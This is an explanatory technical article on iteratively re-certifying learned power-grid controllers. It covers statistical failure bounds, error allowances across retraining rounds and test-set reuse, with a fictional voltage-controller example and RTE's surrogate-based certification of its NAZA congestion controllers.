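# Iterative re-certification of learned controllers in power systems

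## What a learned grid controller is and what certifying it means

A learned controller is a control rule whose parameters come from training on data or simulation, whereas a conventional controller follows a rule that engineers wrote by hand. In a power grid, a learned controller might adjust voltages, switch lines or cut back the output of a wind farm. Certification means producing the evidence for a certificate, which states a safety claim about one version of the controller, the assumptions behind the claim and the conditions it covers. That evidence becomes outdated as engineers retrain the controller and the grid gains new lines, solar farms and kinds of demand. Re-certification means establishing the claim again after such a change. Iterative re-certification makes this a planned routine in which engineers look for failures, change the training in response, and then show that the new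 version meets its safety requirement. Most published work covers one part of that routine at a time.

### One overloaded line

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, illustrates the controller's job with a grid of four substations, two generators and two loads. Suppose demand rises and one of the lines between substations now carries more power than its thermal limit allows. The line heats up, and a prolonged overload can damage it permanently. The operator knows the output of every generator, the demand at every load, and the status and capacity of every line, and has to move power off the overloaded line.

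Switching is a remedy that costs almost nothing. Inside a substation, each line, generator and load connects to one of two busbars (heavy conductors that join equipment together), and moving some connections to the other busbar sends power along different routes. However, the number of possible reconfigurations grows quickly with the number of connections. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has $2^{4+2+1-1}-2^{2+1}-1=55$, and a single substation in the benchmark's larger grids can have over 65,000. The operator can instead redispatch, which means lowering one generator's output and raising another's, or curtail the output of a wind or solar farm. Both options cost money, and generators can change their output only at a limited rate.

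Any of these actions shifts flows across the whole grid, so relieving one line may overload another or push a voltage out of range. Engineers calculate these effects with an AC power flow, the full calculation of voltages and line flows in an alternating-current grid. They usually express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value ("per unit", or p.u.), and a common permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's guideline for operating transmission systems, counts a grid as in its normal state only if voltages and power flows are within operational security limits, among other conditions.

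A grid must also stay within its limits after losing a piece of equipment. Such a loss is called a contingency, and a grid is N-1 secure if it withstands any single credible one. Two identical parallel lines that each carry 60 megawatts against a limit of 100 are not overloaded. But if one trips, the other must carry 120, so the pair is N-1 secure only up to a total of 100 megawatts. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and AI, contrasts this approach with optimising "on average". Planners at PJM, which runs a large part of the eastern US grid, also study the loss of a second element after allowing corrective actions for the first.

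### From rewards to a policy

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trial and error, and for power grids the trials nearly always take place in a simulator. In RL2Grid each step represents five minutes. The controller receives the current state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{survive}}+\beta R_{\text{overload}}+\eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

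The survival term adds a small reward for every step the grid stays up. The overload term rises with spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when they are overloaded, and the cost term penalizes redispatch and energy losses. The designer picks the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$, usually those of a neural network, to increase the expected total reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. The result is a policy, which maps the observed grid state to an action.

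A policy can earn a higher expected reward than another and still break a limit. Suppose the reward is the spare capacity on one line. Policy A holds the line at 90% of its limit at every step, for an average reward of 0.10. Policy B holds it at 85% in 99 steps out of 100 and lets it reach 120% in the other. B's average is 0.99 × 0.15 − 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.1465, which is higher than A's. Multiplying the overload penalty by 25 reverses the ranking. But if B breaks the limit only once in 10,000 steps, the penalty needs a factor of about 2,500, and designers rarely know in advance how often a failure will occur. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most power-system limits must hold at every instant, and that penalty terms can encourage a policy to respect them but cannot guarantee it.

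The benchmark results support this. On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues combined a standard learning algorithm with a rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of capacity. The grid then stayed up for 99% of a simulated month on average. On three larger grids, no method in the comparison exceeded 29%. Even the 99% score does not show that lines stayed within their limits, because the simulator disconnects a line only once an overload has lasted more than two steps. Policies trained without explicit constraints violated the overload limits, and those trained with constraints violated them more severely, perhaps because the constrained problem was harder to learn. Survival also does not establish N-1 security, because the benchmark removes lines at random and does not try every possible loss.

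### What the evidence can establish

If average reward is not sufficient evidence for a certificate, the three main alternatives are a formal proof, a statistical bound and a runtime check. They support quite different claims.

A formal proof covers every state in a defined set $S$. Let $\pi$ be the policy and $h(s,a)$ the largest amount by which any limit is exceeded after action $a$ in state $s$. The proof must show that $h(s,\pi(s))\le 0$ for all $s$ in $S$, including the infinitely many states that nobody simulated. One technique, reachability analysis, computes an enclosure guaranteed to contain every possible trajectory and checks that it contains no unsafe states. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes earlier work that used reachability analysis to verify voltage bounds and stability on a standard 30-bus test grid without simplifying the model. If the policy is learned, the proof must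 also account for the policy itself, which is another complicated function.

Such a proof applies to the real grid only to the extent that its equations and parameters match the grid, or that it allows for the mismatch. *Power System CBFs* identifies two common weaknesses. Some researchers learn a barrier function, which is meant to separate safe from unsafe states, but check it only by experiment, so it is tested rather than proven. Others prove their result on a reduced model that leaves out the power-flow constraints, which is a problem if the certificate concerns line flows.

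Surrogate models, fast approximations that stand in for a slow simulator, require similar care. If engineers can prove that a surrogate's line loadings are never wrong by more than 3 percentage points, they must show loadings of at most 97% on the surrogate to establish that loadings are at most 100% on the full model. Without such an error bound, a proof on the surrogate establishes nothing about the full model. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building control that also covers some power-system work, describes a method that moves each infeasible action to the nearest feasible one but still left voltage violations of up to 0.0104 p.u. The review advises reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee. A guarantee about every step therefore requires reporting the worst violation rather than an average.

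A statistical bound gives up on covering every state. Engineers draw scenarios from a distribution $D$, run the controller on each, and count failures. From the count they infer that

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim D}(\text{failure})\le\varepsilon$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate that the certificate tolerates, and $\delta$ limits the chance that a lucky sample made a worse controller look acceptable. (How many scenarios this takes is a matter for the worked example in the next section.) The method needs no access to the policy's inner workings, which makes it practical for large neural networks. It is also compatible with a known failure. If an ice storm has a probability of one in 100,000 under $D$, a controller that fails in every ice storm can still satisfy a bound of one in 1,000.

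Here, the simulator must evaluate each scenario correctly, and the scenarios must resemble what the controller will meet in service. Simulated weather and demand can be realistic and still miss the combination that causes trouble. Independence is also easy to get wrong, because 288 five-minute steps from one windy day do not amount to 288 independent tests. Checking N-1 security depends less on random sampling, because engineers can test the loss of each component in turn in every sampled state. On RL2Grid's 118-substation grids, which have 186 lines and 62 generators, that means 248 cases per state for lines and generators alone.

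A runtime check is narrower still, covering one proposed action during operation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a design in which software simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the software searches a small set of prepared alternatives and substitutes an admissible one that changes as few controls as possible.

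This depends on accurate measurements and an accurate short-term model. In Malik's equations, the grid's next state depends on the present state, the action and a disturbance, such as a sudden outage, but the formula for the check leaves out the disturbance. An action can also pass the check and lead to a state from which no good action remains. In Malik's tests on a 14-bus grid, with episodes of at most 200 steps, the learned policy lasted 164 steps on average without the check and 188 with it. A random policy limited to safe actions lasted 102. The check therefore helped, but these figures are hard to reconcile with Malik's claim that it enforces safety whatever the quality of the policy. They are also a reason to certify the policy, the check and the fallback action together, since the grid is affected only by their combined behaviour.

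### The cycle

The closest thing to a full procedure from within the grid sector is in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* ("Artificial intelligence in grid control technology"), a German study by Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025) for the engineering association VDE. It proposes four steps for AI in grid control generally: specify requirements, develop the model, test it against the requirements, and operate it under monitoring. The cycle below applies these steps to a learned controller and shows explicitly how failure leads back to retraining.

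1. Engineers define the requirement and the operating domain, meaning the grid states, topologies and disturbances that the certificate will cover. For the overloaded line this might be: no line above its thermal limit and no voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., after any single loss, for demand up to 110% of last year's peak. Stiasny and colleagues want the requirement to name the test data and physical models too, so that somebody can check it.
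2. They train a policy.
3. They freeze a version. A controller that goes on learning after its test is no longer the controller they tested.
4. They certify that version by proof, statistical testing, runtime checks or some combination.
5. If it fails, they diagnose why. The reward may have made an overload worthwhile, or training may never have included the outage in question. Sometimes no available action could have saved the grid, and then more training is pointless.
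6. They revise the reward, the training scenarios or the controller's design. They may also relax the requirement, but Stiasny and colleagues allow this only where it agrees with the risk assessment. Otherwise any controller could pass eventually.
7. They retrain, freeze the new version and certify again. Retraining can alter the policy's behaviour anywhere, so a repair for one outage may cause a regression, a failure in a case that the earlier version handled.
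8. They deploy the version that passed, keep a fallback ready, and monitor both the controller and the assumptions in its certificate.

When a controller fails in operation, engineers should return to the first step and extend the requirement to cover that type of failure before retraining. Stiasny and colleagues argue that adapting a model to the one case it got wrong is insufficient, because the test criteria stay the same. The old test missed the failure, so engineers learn very little about similar cases by running it again after retraining on that single case.

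Not every round needs a new policy. The study's own example is an optimisation program that proposes settings for protection devices, which disconnect faulty parts of a grid. The settings are then tested against simulated faults. If conditions on the grid change, engineers update the requirements and test the existing model against them, and it may pass. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues, 2026) applies a related process to protection settings, with explicit criteria for moving from specification to offline development and then to supervised operation.

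One-shot training, by contrast, means training a controller once and assessing it once, with no plan to retrain it if it fails. Much research works this way, and it is sensible for comparing algorithms. One advantage is that the designers have not yet used the test results to improve the controller. Designers who repeat the cycle lose this advantage unless they use fresh scenarios for each statistical test.

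A controller trained only once has no fallback when grid conditions change during service. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that a model with good offline results may become unreliable once the grid no longer matches its training assumptions. VSL, a Dutch metrology institute, likewise reports that one-off software verification is insufficient for machine learning in changing environments, though its work concerns data analysis such as congestion forecasting, not control.

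### No common scheme so far

"Certified" often has a stricter sense than the one used here. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, used it to mean written assurance by a third party that a product conforms to specified requirements, and found that no method existed for certifying machine-learning software in this sense. Older standards assume that programmers write the rules. When a system learns its rules, the specification must also cover the data and the training process.

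Power companies have several projects under way, but no common certification scheme for learned grid controllers appears to have been adopted in 2025 or 2026, so the word "certified" should not be taken to imply one. The largest project is an American initiative that EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, announced in August 2026 with more than 25 founding members, including PJM and the reliability organisation NERC. According to EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page, the initiative plans to produce, among other things, a risk file for each AI system that lists test results, limitations and the events that should trigger a reassessment. Version 1.0 is due 13 to 18 months into the project and the full toolkit in 2028. EPRI describes the initiative as a framework for assessing operational risk, which falls short of certifying a controller.

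VDE's *Better management of complexity in the power grid with AI* (2025) presents the German four-step process as a proposal and asks regulators to clarify what they require. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* offers grid operators a self-assessment of their readiness for AI. No US state utility commission had specifically addressed utilities' operational AI by August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). For now, an operator who wants a certificate has to choose the claim to be certified, the test scenarios and the pass mark, and defend those choices.

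## One controller through three rounds of testing: a worked example

This example follows a controller that regulates voltage on a regional grid with a lot of solar power. It adjusts transformers and the solar farms' reactive power (the part of an alternating-current flow that raises or lowers voltage), and it should keep every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. The grid, the controller and its test results are fictional, but the calculations are real. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) describes a real counterpart, also tested in simulation, that curtails power to clear voltage and line violations. The researchers divided their cases once, into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. That gives one test set, which is enough for one assessment, but the fictional controller will be assessed three times and needs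 three.

The engineers require 95% confidence that the controller fails in under 0.1% of scenarios. A scenario is one simulated hour whose demand, weather and outages they draw at random from a fixed distribution $D$. One power line, Line 7, is out of service in 2% of scenarios, and demand is very low in 5%.

The controller fails a scenario if any voltage leaves the permitted range at any step, or if the simulated grid collapses before the hour is over. The test checks both conditions because a policy can pass one and fail the other. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies without access to their inner workings, combines task failures and safety violations in the same way. One simulated robot policy in that paper failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%.

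### How large a clean test must be

Let $p$ be the controller's true failure probability under $D$. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers want a controller with $p = 0.001$ to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they need

$$(1-p)^n\le\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2994.2$$

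They therefore need 2,995 scenarios without a failure. A worse controller has a smaller chance of passing, so the calculation also covers every $p$ above 0.001.

Conversely, $n$ scenarios without a failure give an upper bound of $1-\delta^{1/n}$ on the failure probability, or roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Stricter limits require many more scenarios. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. Going from 95% to 99% increases the voltage test only from 2,995 scenarios to 4,603.

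The number of scenarios needed also depends on the formula. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, certify a heating controller with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. With no failures, it bounds the failure probability by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. The engineers would need about 1.5 million scenarios to get that below 0.1%, because the inequality doesn't account for failures being rare. They can still follow the study's order of work, which is to freeze the model and the policy, set the error margins on one sample, and certify on another.

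The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a controller that passes is acceptable. If a company tested 100 controllers that each failed in exactly 0.1% of scenarios, about five would pass, and all five certificates would be wrong.

### An error allowance for several rounds

By the same arithmetic, repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. A controller that fails in exactly 0.1% of scenarios passes one test of 2,995 scenarios about 5% of the time. If ten such controllers each take an independent test, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A team that retrains after every failure and stops at the first pass has a similar chance of a false pass over ten rounds if its retraining achieves nothing.

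The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned rounds. The chance that at least one bad version passes is at most the sum of the chances in the individual rounds (the union bound), so allowing 1.67% in each of three rounds limits the overall chance to 5%.

| Planned rounds | Error allowance per round | Clean scenarios per round | Scenarios if every round is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
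| 3 | 1.67% | 4,093 | 12,279 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,296 | 52,960 |

Planning for ten rounds makes each test only 77% larger than it would be for a single round, because the number of scenarios grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. The expense comes from drawing new scenarios for every test.

The engineers must choose the number of rounds before they see any results. If they plan three and the controller fails all three, they have no allowance left for a fourth. They could avoid this by using half of the remaining allowance in each round (2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on), so that it never runs out. A fourth round would then need 5,766 clean scenarios. The team in this invented example plans three rounds with equal allowances.

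### Round one: 37 failures

The first version fails 37 of its 4,093 scenarios. Line 7 is out in 31 of those failures. Only 82 scenarios have line 7 out, so the controller fails 38% of them. The other six failures happen at very high evening demand.

For a test with failures, the zero-failure formula generalises to the Clopper-Pearson bound. After $k$ failures in $n$ scenarios, the upper bound $p_U$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability only $\delta$:

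$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\delta$$

When $k=0$, the left side simplifies to $(1-p_U)^n$. Statistical software can compute $p_U$ as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. In round one, the observed rate is 0.90% and the bound is about 1.27%, so the controller is far from the limit.

The gap between the observed failure rate and its upper bound matters more when the observed rate is close to the limit. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of each policy and allowed a failure rate of 5%. They rejected one policy for a simulated car that failed in 4.60% of episodes because its upper bound was 5.10%.

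A rule that permits no failures is also hard on good controllers. One that fails in only 0.01% of scenarios, ten times better than required, has a 34% chance of at least one failure in 4,093. Its engineers might then retrain a controller that had nothing wrong with it. They can reduce this risk by allowing a failure or two and running a larger test. These are the figures for a single test at 95% confidence:

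| Failures allowed | Scenarios needed | Chance that a controller failing at 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

The engineers have to pick a row before testing. Suppose they instead run 2,995 scenarios, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,742 in the hope of qualifying under the next row. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a paper on auditing AI agents, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a test size or pass rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration.

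GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while early results show that certification is still achievable. Giving up early is harmless, since it can only reduce the number of passes. But if the final size of the test depends on the failures so far, their fixed-size bound no longer holds. Engineers who want to check results during the test can use an anytime-valid bound, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes as an alternative to an interval for a fixed $n$.

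### More outages in training, the same share in the test

The round-one failures occur when Line 7 is out, because power then takes a longer route and the voltage at the far end sags. Training included this outage in only 2% of scenarios, and the penalty for low voltage was too small for such rare failures to affect the policy much. The engineers raise the outage's share of training scenarios to 20% and multiply the low-voltage penalty by four.

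They can do this because the training distribution is only a means of producing a good policy. The certified claim depends instead on the test distribution, since "under 0.1%" means under 0.1% of scenarios drawn from $D$. If the engineers tested the first version with Line 7 out in half of all scenarios, it would fail about 19% of the time instead of 0.9%, and each figure would be correct for its own test distribution.

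It is possible to test on a different distribution $Q$ and correct for it afterwards. Each scenario $\xi_i$ gets a weight equal to its probability under $D$ divided by its probability under $Q$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\xi_i)F(\xi_i),\qquad w(\xi)=\frac{D(\xi)}{Q(\xi)}$$

Here $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. When Line 7 is out in half the test scenarios, an outage scenario has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and any other scenario has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted estimate is again 0.9%.

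The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to this weighted sum because it assumes that every failure counts equally. The engineers would need a bound that treats the two groups separately. Only about 2,046 of the 4,093 scenarios would have Line 7 in service, and those represent 98% of $D$, so even with no failures the bound would be about 0.2%, twice the limit. Oversampling an outage is a good way to find failures and estimate how bad they are, but it leaves too few ordinary scenarios to show that ordinary operation is safe.

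*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a test procedure for controllers of simulated paper and chemical plants. The procedure searches for failures near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, but evaluates each policy on fresh scenarios from a fixed "contract" distribution. It uses separate data for the search, for training the model that predicts whether a policy is safe, and for calibrating that model. It uses weights like those above only to steer the search towards conditions that are likely in service.

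Their results also show that the method is less reliable when the contract distribution is wrong. Normally, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, still about double the original rate.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, ran one round of a similar cycle on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a policy, calculated lower and upper bounds on its violation rate, trained it further from states whose safety was in doubt, and calculated the bounds again. The upper bound fell from 41% to 18%, whereas it was 45% after the same amount of ordinary extra training. This is encouraging for targeted retraining, but they do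 not specify whether the second set of bounds uses the original starting states or the new ones, so the upper bounds from before and after retraining are not strictly comparable.

### Why the old scenarios cannot certify the new version

The team now has a retrained controller and 4,093 saved scenarios. Rerunning the scenarios would be quick, and a clean result would look like the evidence needed for the certificate.

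In the worst case, the engineers add the 37 failed scenarios to the training data, and the policy learns 37 exceptions, each of which applies to only one scenario. The new version passes the old test without a failure but still fails in about 0.9% of new scenarios, as before. Retraining usually does better than this, but the engineers cannot use the old test to tell a real improvement from memorised exceptions.

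Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give the general explanation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The usual guarantees assume that the model is independent of the test data. That assumption is false once test results influence the next model, even if nobody trains on the test data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) notes that dividing the error allowance among the rounds does not fix this by itself. It works if each round also has a new test set.

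The damage from reuse depends on how much the developers learn. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the results of earlier tests fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of results, and so at most $2^k$ next models to guard against. A union bound can cover them all if $k$ is small. A bare "fail" is at most one bit, but a list of which 37 scenarios failed out of 4,093 takes about 300 bits, and no practical test can cover $2^{300}$ possibilities.

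If the engineers want to reuse a test set, someone else should hold it and report only whether each version passed. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large such a set must be for software teams that update a model repeatedly. Over $H$ rounds of pass or fail there are $2^H$ possible histories, so each test must meet an error allowance of $\delta/2^H$. The number of scenarios needed grows only with the logarithm of $2^H/\delta$. For the voltage controller, one sealed set of 5,073 scenarios would cover three rounds.

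The team can reduce the number of scenarios it needs further by retiring the test set the first time the controller passes. The controller can then reach round three only by failing the first two rounds, so there is only one possible history. Renggli and colleagues show that an allowance of $\delta/H$ is enough in this case. The team could use the same 4,093 scenarios for all three rounds instead of 12,279.

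The drawback of a sealed test set is that the developers don't find out what went wrong. To diagnose failures, they would need a separate set of scenarios that they could examine freely. When simulations run quickly, it is simpler to draw a new test each time and give the developers the old one, as the invented team does. A sealed set makes more sense if each scenario takes hours to simulate or comes from scarce field measurements. A surrogate model can also reduce the number of slow simulations, as in the French case below.

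Several other schemes release slightly more or slightly less information. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm returns one bit of confirmation if a result on the training data also holds on the test data, and a deliberately noisy number if it doesn't. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes answering only yes or no. *The Ladder* (2015), on machine-learning competitions, finds that an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, and that a more restrictive leaderboard slows this growth to a power of the logarithm of that number.

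Giving only yes-or-no answers leaks less information about the test cases, but the error allowance still has to shrink with repeated testing. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a study of medical software with co-authors from the US drug regulator, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who submitted 50 modified models to the same 100 test cases. The developer learned only whether each model was approved, and made further changes in whatever direction had led to approval. All the modifications were worse than the original. With no correction for the repeated tests, the procedure approved at least one of them in 75% of simulations, against a target of 10%. With suitable corrections, the rate stayed at 10%.

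Corrections can make it hard to approve real improvements. In a second simulation, where most updates were beneficial, Feng and colleagues' simplest correction approved two updates on average, while a method that required the developer to write an update plan in advance approved 5.5. The second method approves more because most updates stay close to the plan, which leaves less room to exploit the test. Grid engineers could also commit to a retraining plan, though nobody seems to have tried this with a grid controller.

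Evidence from image classification suggests that casual reuse of a test set does less harm in practice than the worst case, but it only weakly supports reusing the voltage test. Researchers have reused the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that accuracy fell when others built new versions of these test sets, but newer models still outperformed older ones, and there was little or no sign that reuse had caused the drop. These benchmarks measure average accuracy, and their users are not supposed to train on the test images. The voltage engineers, by contrast, train on the exact scenarios that failed, and a handful of failures decides whether the controller passes.

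### Round two: a regression at low demand

The engineers freeze the second version and draw 4,093 new scenarios from $D$. Line 7 no longer causes trouble, but the controller fails five scenarios, all on sunny days with very low demand and all because a voltage rises above 1.05. The upper bound is about 0.30%, three times the limit.

They then run the first version on the same five scenarios, and it passes every one, so these failures are a regression caused by the previous repair. Because of the heavier penalty for low voltage, the policy learned to keep voltages high everywhere as a precaution. This helps when a line is out, but it leaves no room below the upper limit when demand is low and the solar farms are exporting.

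Before this test, the team had also run the second version on the 37 scenarios that the controller failed in round one, and it passed them all. These scenarios form the regression suite, a permanent set of known problems that every later version has to handle. If the suite had been the only test, the team would have deployed the second version.

Regression tests and certification tests need different scenarios because regression tests check whether old failures have come back, while certification tests estimate the failure rate under $D$. Engineers choose the regression scenarios deliberately, can add variations on each failure, and can run them as often as they like during training. But these scenarios are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the failure rate under $D$. A certification test uses a random sample, which may well contain no scenario resembling a rare failure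 from two years ago.

Comparing versions directly can also reveal side effects that neither test was designed to find. Renggli and colleagues built a system that lets a team reject an update if it changes more than, say, 10% of the previous model's predictions. Measuring this doesn't require knowing which predictions are correct. For the voltage controller, the engineers could run both versions on thousands of unused scenarios and look at where the actions differ most. They would probably have noticed the second version's higher voltages at low demand before the certification test. A large difference isn't a failure, since a useful repair has to change something. Engineers can also try to limit the change by altering only part of the policy, but such local repairs raise questions of proof, discussed later.

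### Round three: a pass, and what it covers

For the third version, the engineers raise the share of low-demand scenarios in training from 5% to 15%. They keep the extra Line 7 outages and apply the heavier penalty to high voltages as well as low ones. The regression suite now has 42 scenarios, and the new version passes them all. They freeze it, draw another 4,093 scenarios from $D$, and find no failures.

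This gives an upper bound just under 0.1%, with 98.3% confidence for this round alone. The certificate should state 95% confidence, because the team had three chances to pass. It should also record the two failed rounds so that readers can check the 95% figure.

The certificate holds only for $D$. Suppose the third version's true failure rate is 1.5% when demand is very low and zero otherwise. If demand is very low in 5% of scenarios, the overall failure rate is 0.075%, within the limit. New solar farms then reduce demand on the grid, making it very low in 15% of hours. With unchanged parameters, the controller now fails in 0.225% of scenarios, more than twice the limit.

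The engineers should respond by changing $D$ openly. They write down the new distribution, give the evidence for it, and test the existing controller on fresh scenarios drawn from it, with a new error allowance. They must not adjust $D$ after a failed test merely because the failures seem unrealistic. A simulator can produce conditions that never occur, but the evidence for this should come from measurements of the grid. The revised distribution then needs a new test, because the earlier failures influenced the revision.

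## France's congestion controllers: estimating the probability of failure

The fictional voltage team could simulate thousands of new scenarios for every version of its controller. At RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, a realistic simulation of a single scenario can take minutes. RTE's NAZA controllers (from the French for "new adaptive zonal automata") prevent overloads in small areas of the grid. They are conventional rather than learned controllers, and use model predictive control, which optimises the next actions over an explicit model of the grid. To certify them, RTE's researchers train a surrogate model. Their method uses only the scenarios and their outcomes, so it could in principle also be applied to a learned controller.

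### Fifteen seconds at a time

Each controller covers about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kilovolt network. In *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, Parisot (2025) places it between the protection devices, which react within milliseconds, and the central control room, which plans from days to minutes ahead. The controller can curtail wind and solar farms, charge or discharge batteries, and switch connections within its area.

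Every 15 seconds the controller takes new measurements and calculates the best sequence of actions for the coming steps. It carries out only the first set of actions, then starts again. RTE's *Orientations stratégiques de la R&D 2025-2028* (2025) gives the underlying grid model, which in simplified notation is

$$F_{t+1}=F_t+M\,u_t$$

Here $F_t$ is the flow on each line, $u_t$ is the set of actions, and the matrix $M$ gives how much each action shifts each flow. The optimisation weighs overloads against lost output and the cost of each action. Some actions take longer than one cycle. In the plan's example, a battery responds within 5 seconds, but a 36-megawatt curtailment takes 45 seconds.

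RTE needs such controllers because it no longer builds enough capacity to carry all renewable output at all times. It postpones or scales down some new infrastructure, curtails renewable producers when the grid would otherwise overload, and pays them for the loss (RTE, 2025). Curtailment due to the size of the grid rose from 0.08–0.16% of renewable output in 2022 to 0.52–0.66% in 2024, against a national target of 0.3% (RTE, 2026). Acting close to real time helps RTE avoid curtailing more than necessary.

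There were 8 controllers in service at the end of 2023 and 18 a year later. *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, gives targets of 10 more in each of 2025 and 2026 and 15 more in each of 2027 and 2028, which would bring the total to 68. In *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025), Houdouin and Saludjian expect around 200 by 2035, which would require adding about 19 a year after 2028.

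### Simulating only the uncertain cases

RTE's researchers want to know how often a line becomes overloaded in scenarios that the controller should be able to manage. They could simulate every scenario, as the voltage team did, but Houdouin and Saludjian say there could be millions. At two minutes each, a million simulations would take one processor nearly four years.

Whether RTE needs millions of simulations depends on the failure rate it will tolerate, which its researchers don't specify. By the binomial bound in the worked example, 2,995 simulations without a failure would be enough for a limit of 0.1%. That is manageable for one zone, but 200 zones, each with its own lines and generators, would need about 600,000 simulations for every new version of the controller.

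Many of those simulations would be a waste of time, because a zone full of wind farms won't overload on a day without wind. Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies*, therefore trained a surrogate to recognise the obvious cases. Their workflow has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios. Each one lists the renewable power available at every node of the zone, with realistic correlations between neighbouring sites.
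2. Use the surrogate to predict the loading of each line, and from that the probability of an overload.
3. If the probability is very close to 0 or 1, keep the prediction. Otherwise run the simulator.
4. Add the new simulation results to the surrogate's training data.
5. Update the estimated failure probability and its confidence interval, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction and its standard deviation. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes. Apart from a small noise term, the correlation between the outcomes of two scenarios a distance $d$ apart is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, so it falls with distance at a rate set by the length $\ell$. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes already simulated, and its standard deviation is small where many simulated scenarios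 lie nearby.

An ordinary confidence interval would treat the surrogate's predictions as facts. To avoid this, Houdouin and colleagues label each predicted scenario safe ($w_i=1$) or unsafe ($w_i=0$) by a random draw that uses the predicted probability. They write $q_i$ for the probability that the label is correct, and estimate the share of safe scenarios as

$$\hat p_{\text{safe}}=\frac{\sum_i \left(w_i-(1-q_i)\right)}{\sum_i (2q_i-1)}$$

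If every scenario is simulated, every $q_i$ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary proportion. Uncertain labels add a variance term that widens the interval.

However, the formula only works if safe and unsafe scenarios are equally likely to be mislabeled, which isn't true of these labels. Suppose the surrogate correctly gives 90% of scenarios a 99% chance of being safe and the other 10% a 1% chance. The true safe share is 89.2%, but with many scenarios the formula gives about 90.8%, so it understates the failure rate. Averaging the predicted probabilities would give the right answer. The error shrinks as the accepted predictions get closer to certainty, but even a small error matters when certifying a small failure rate.

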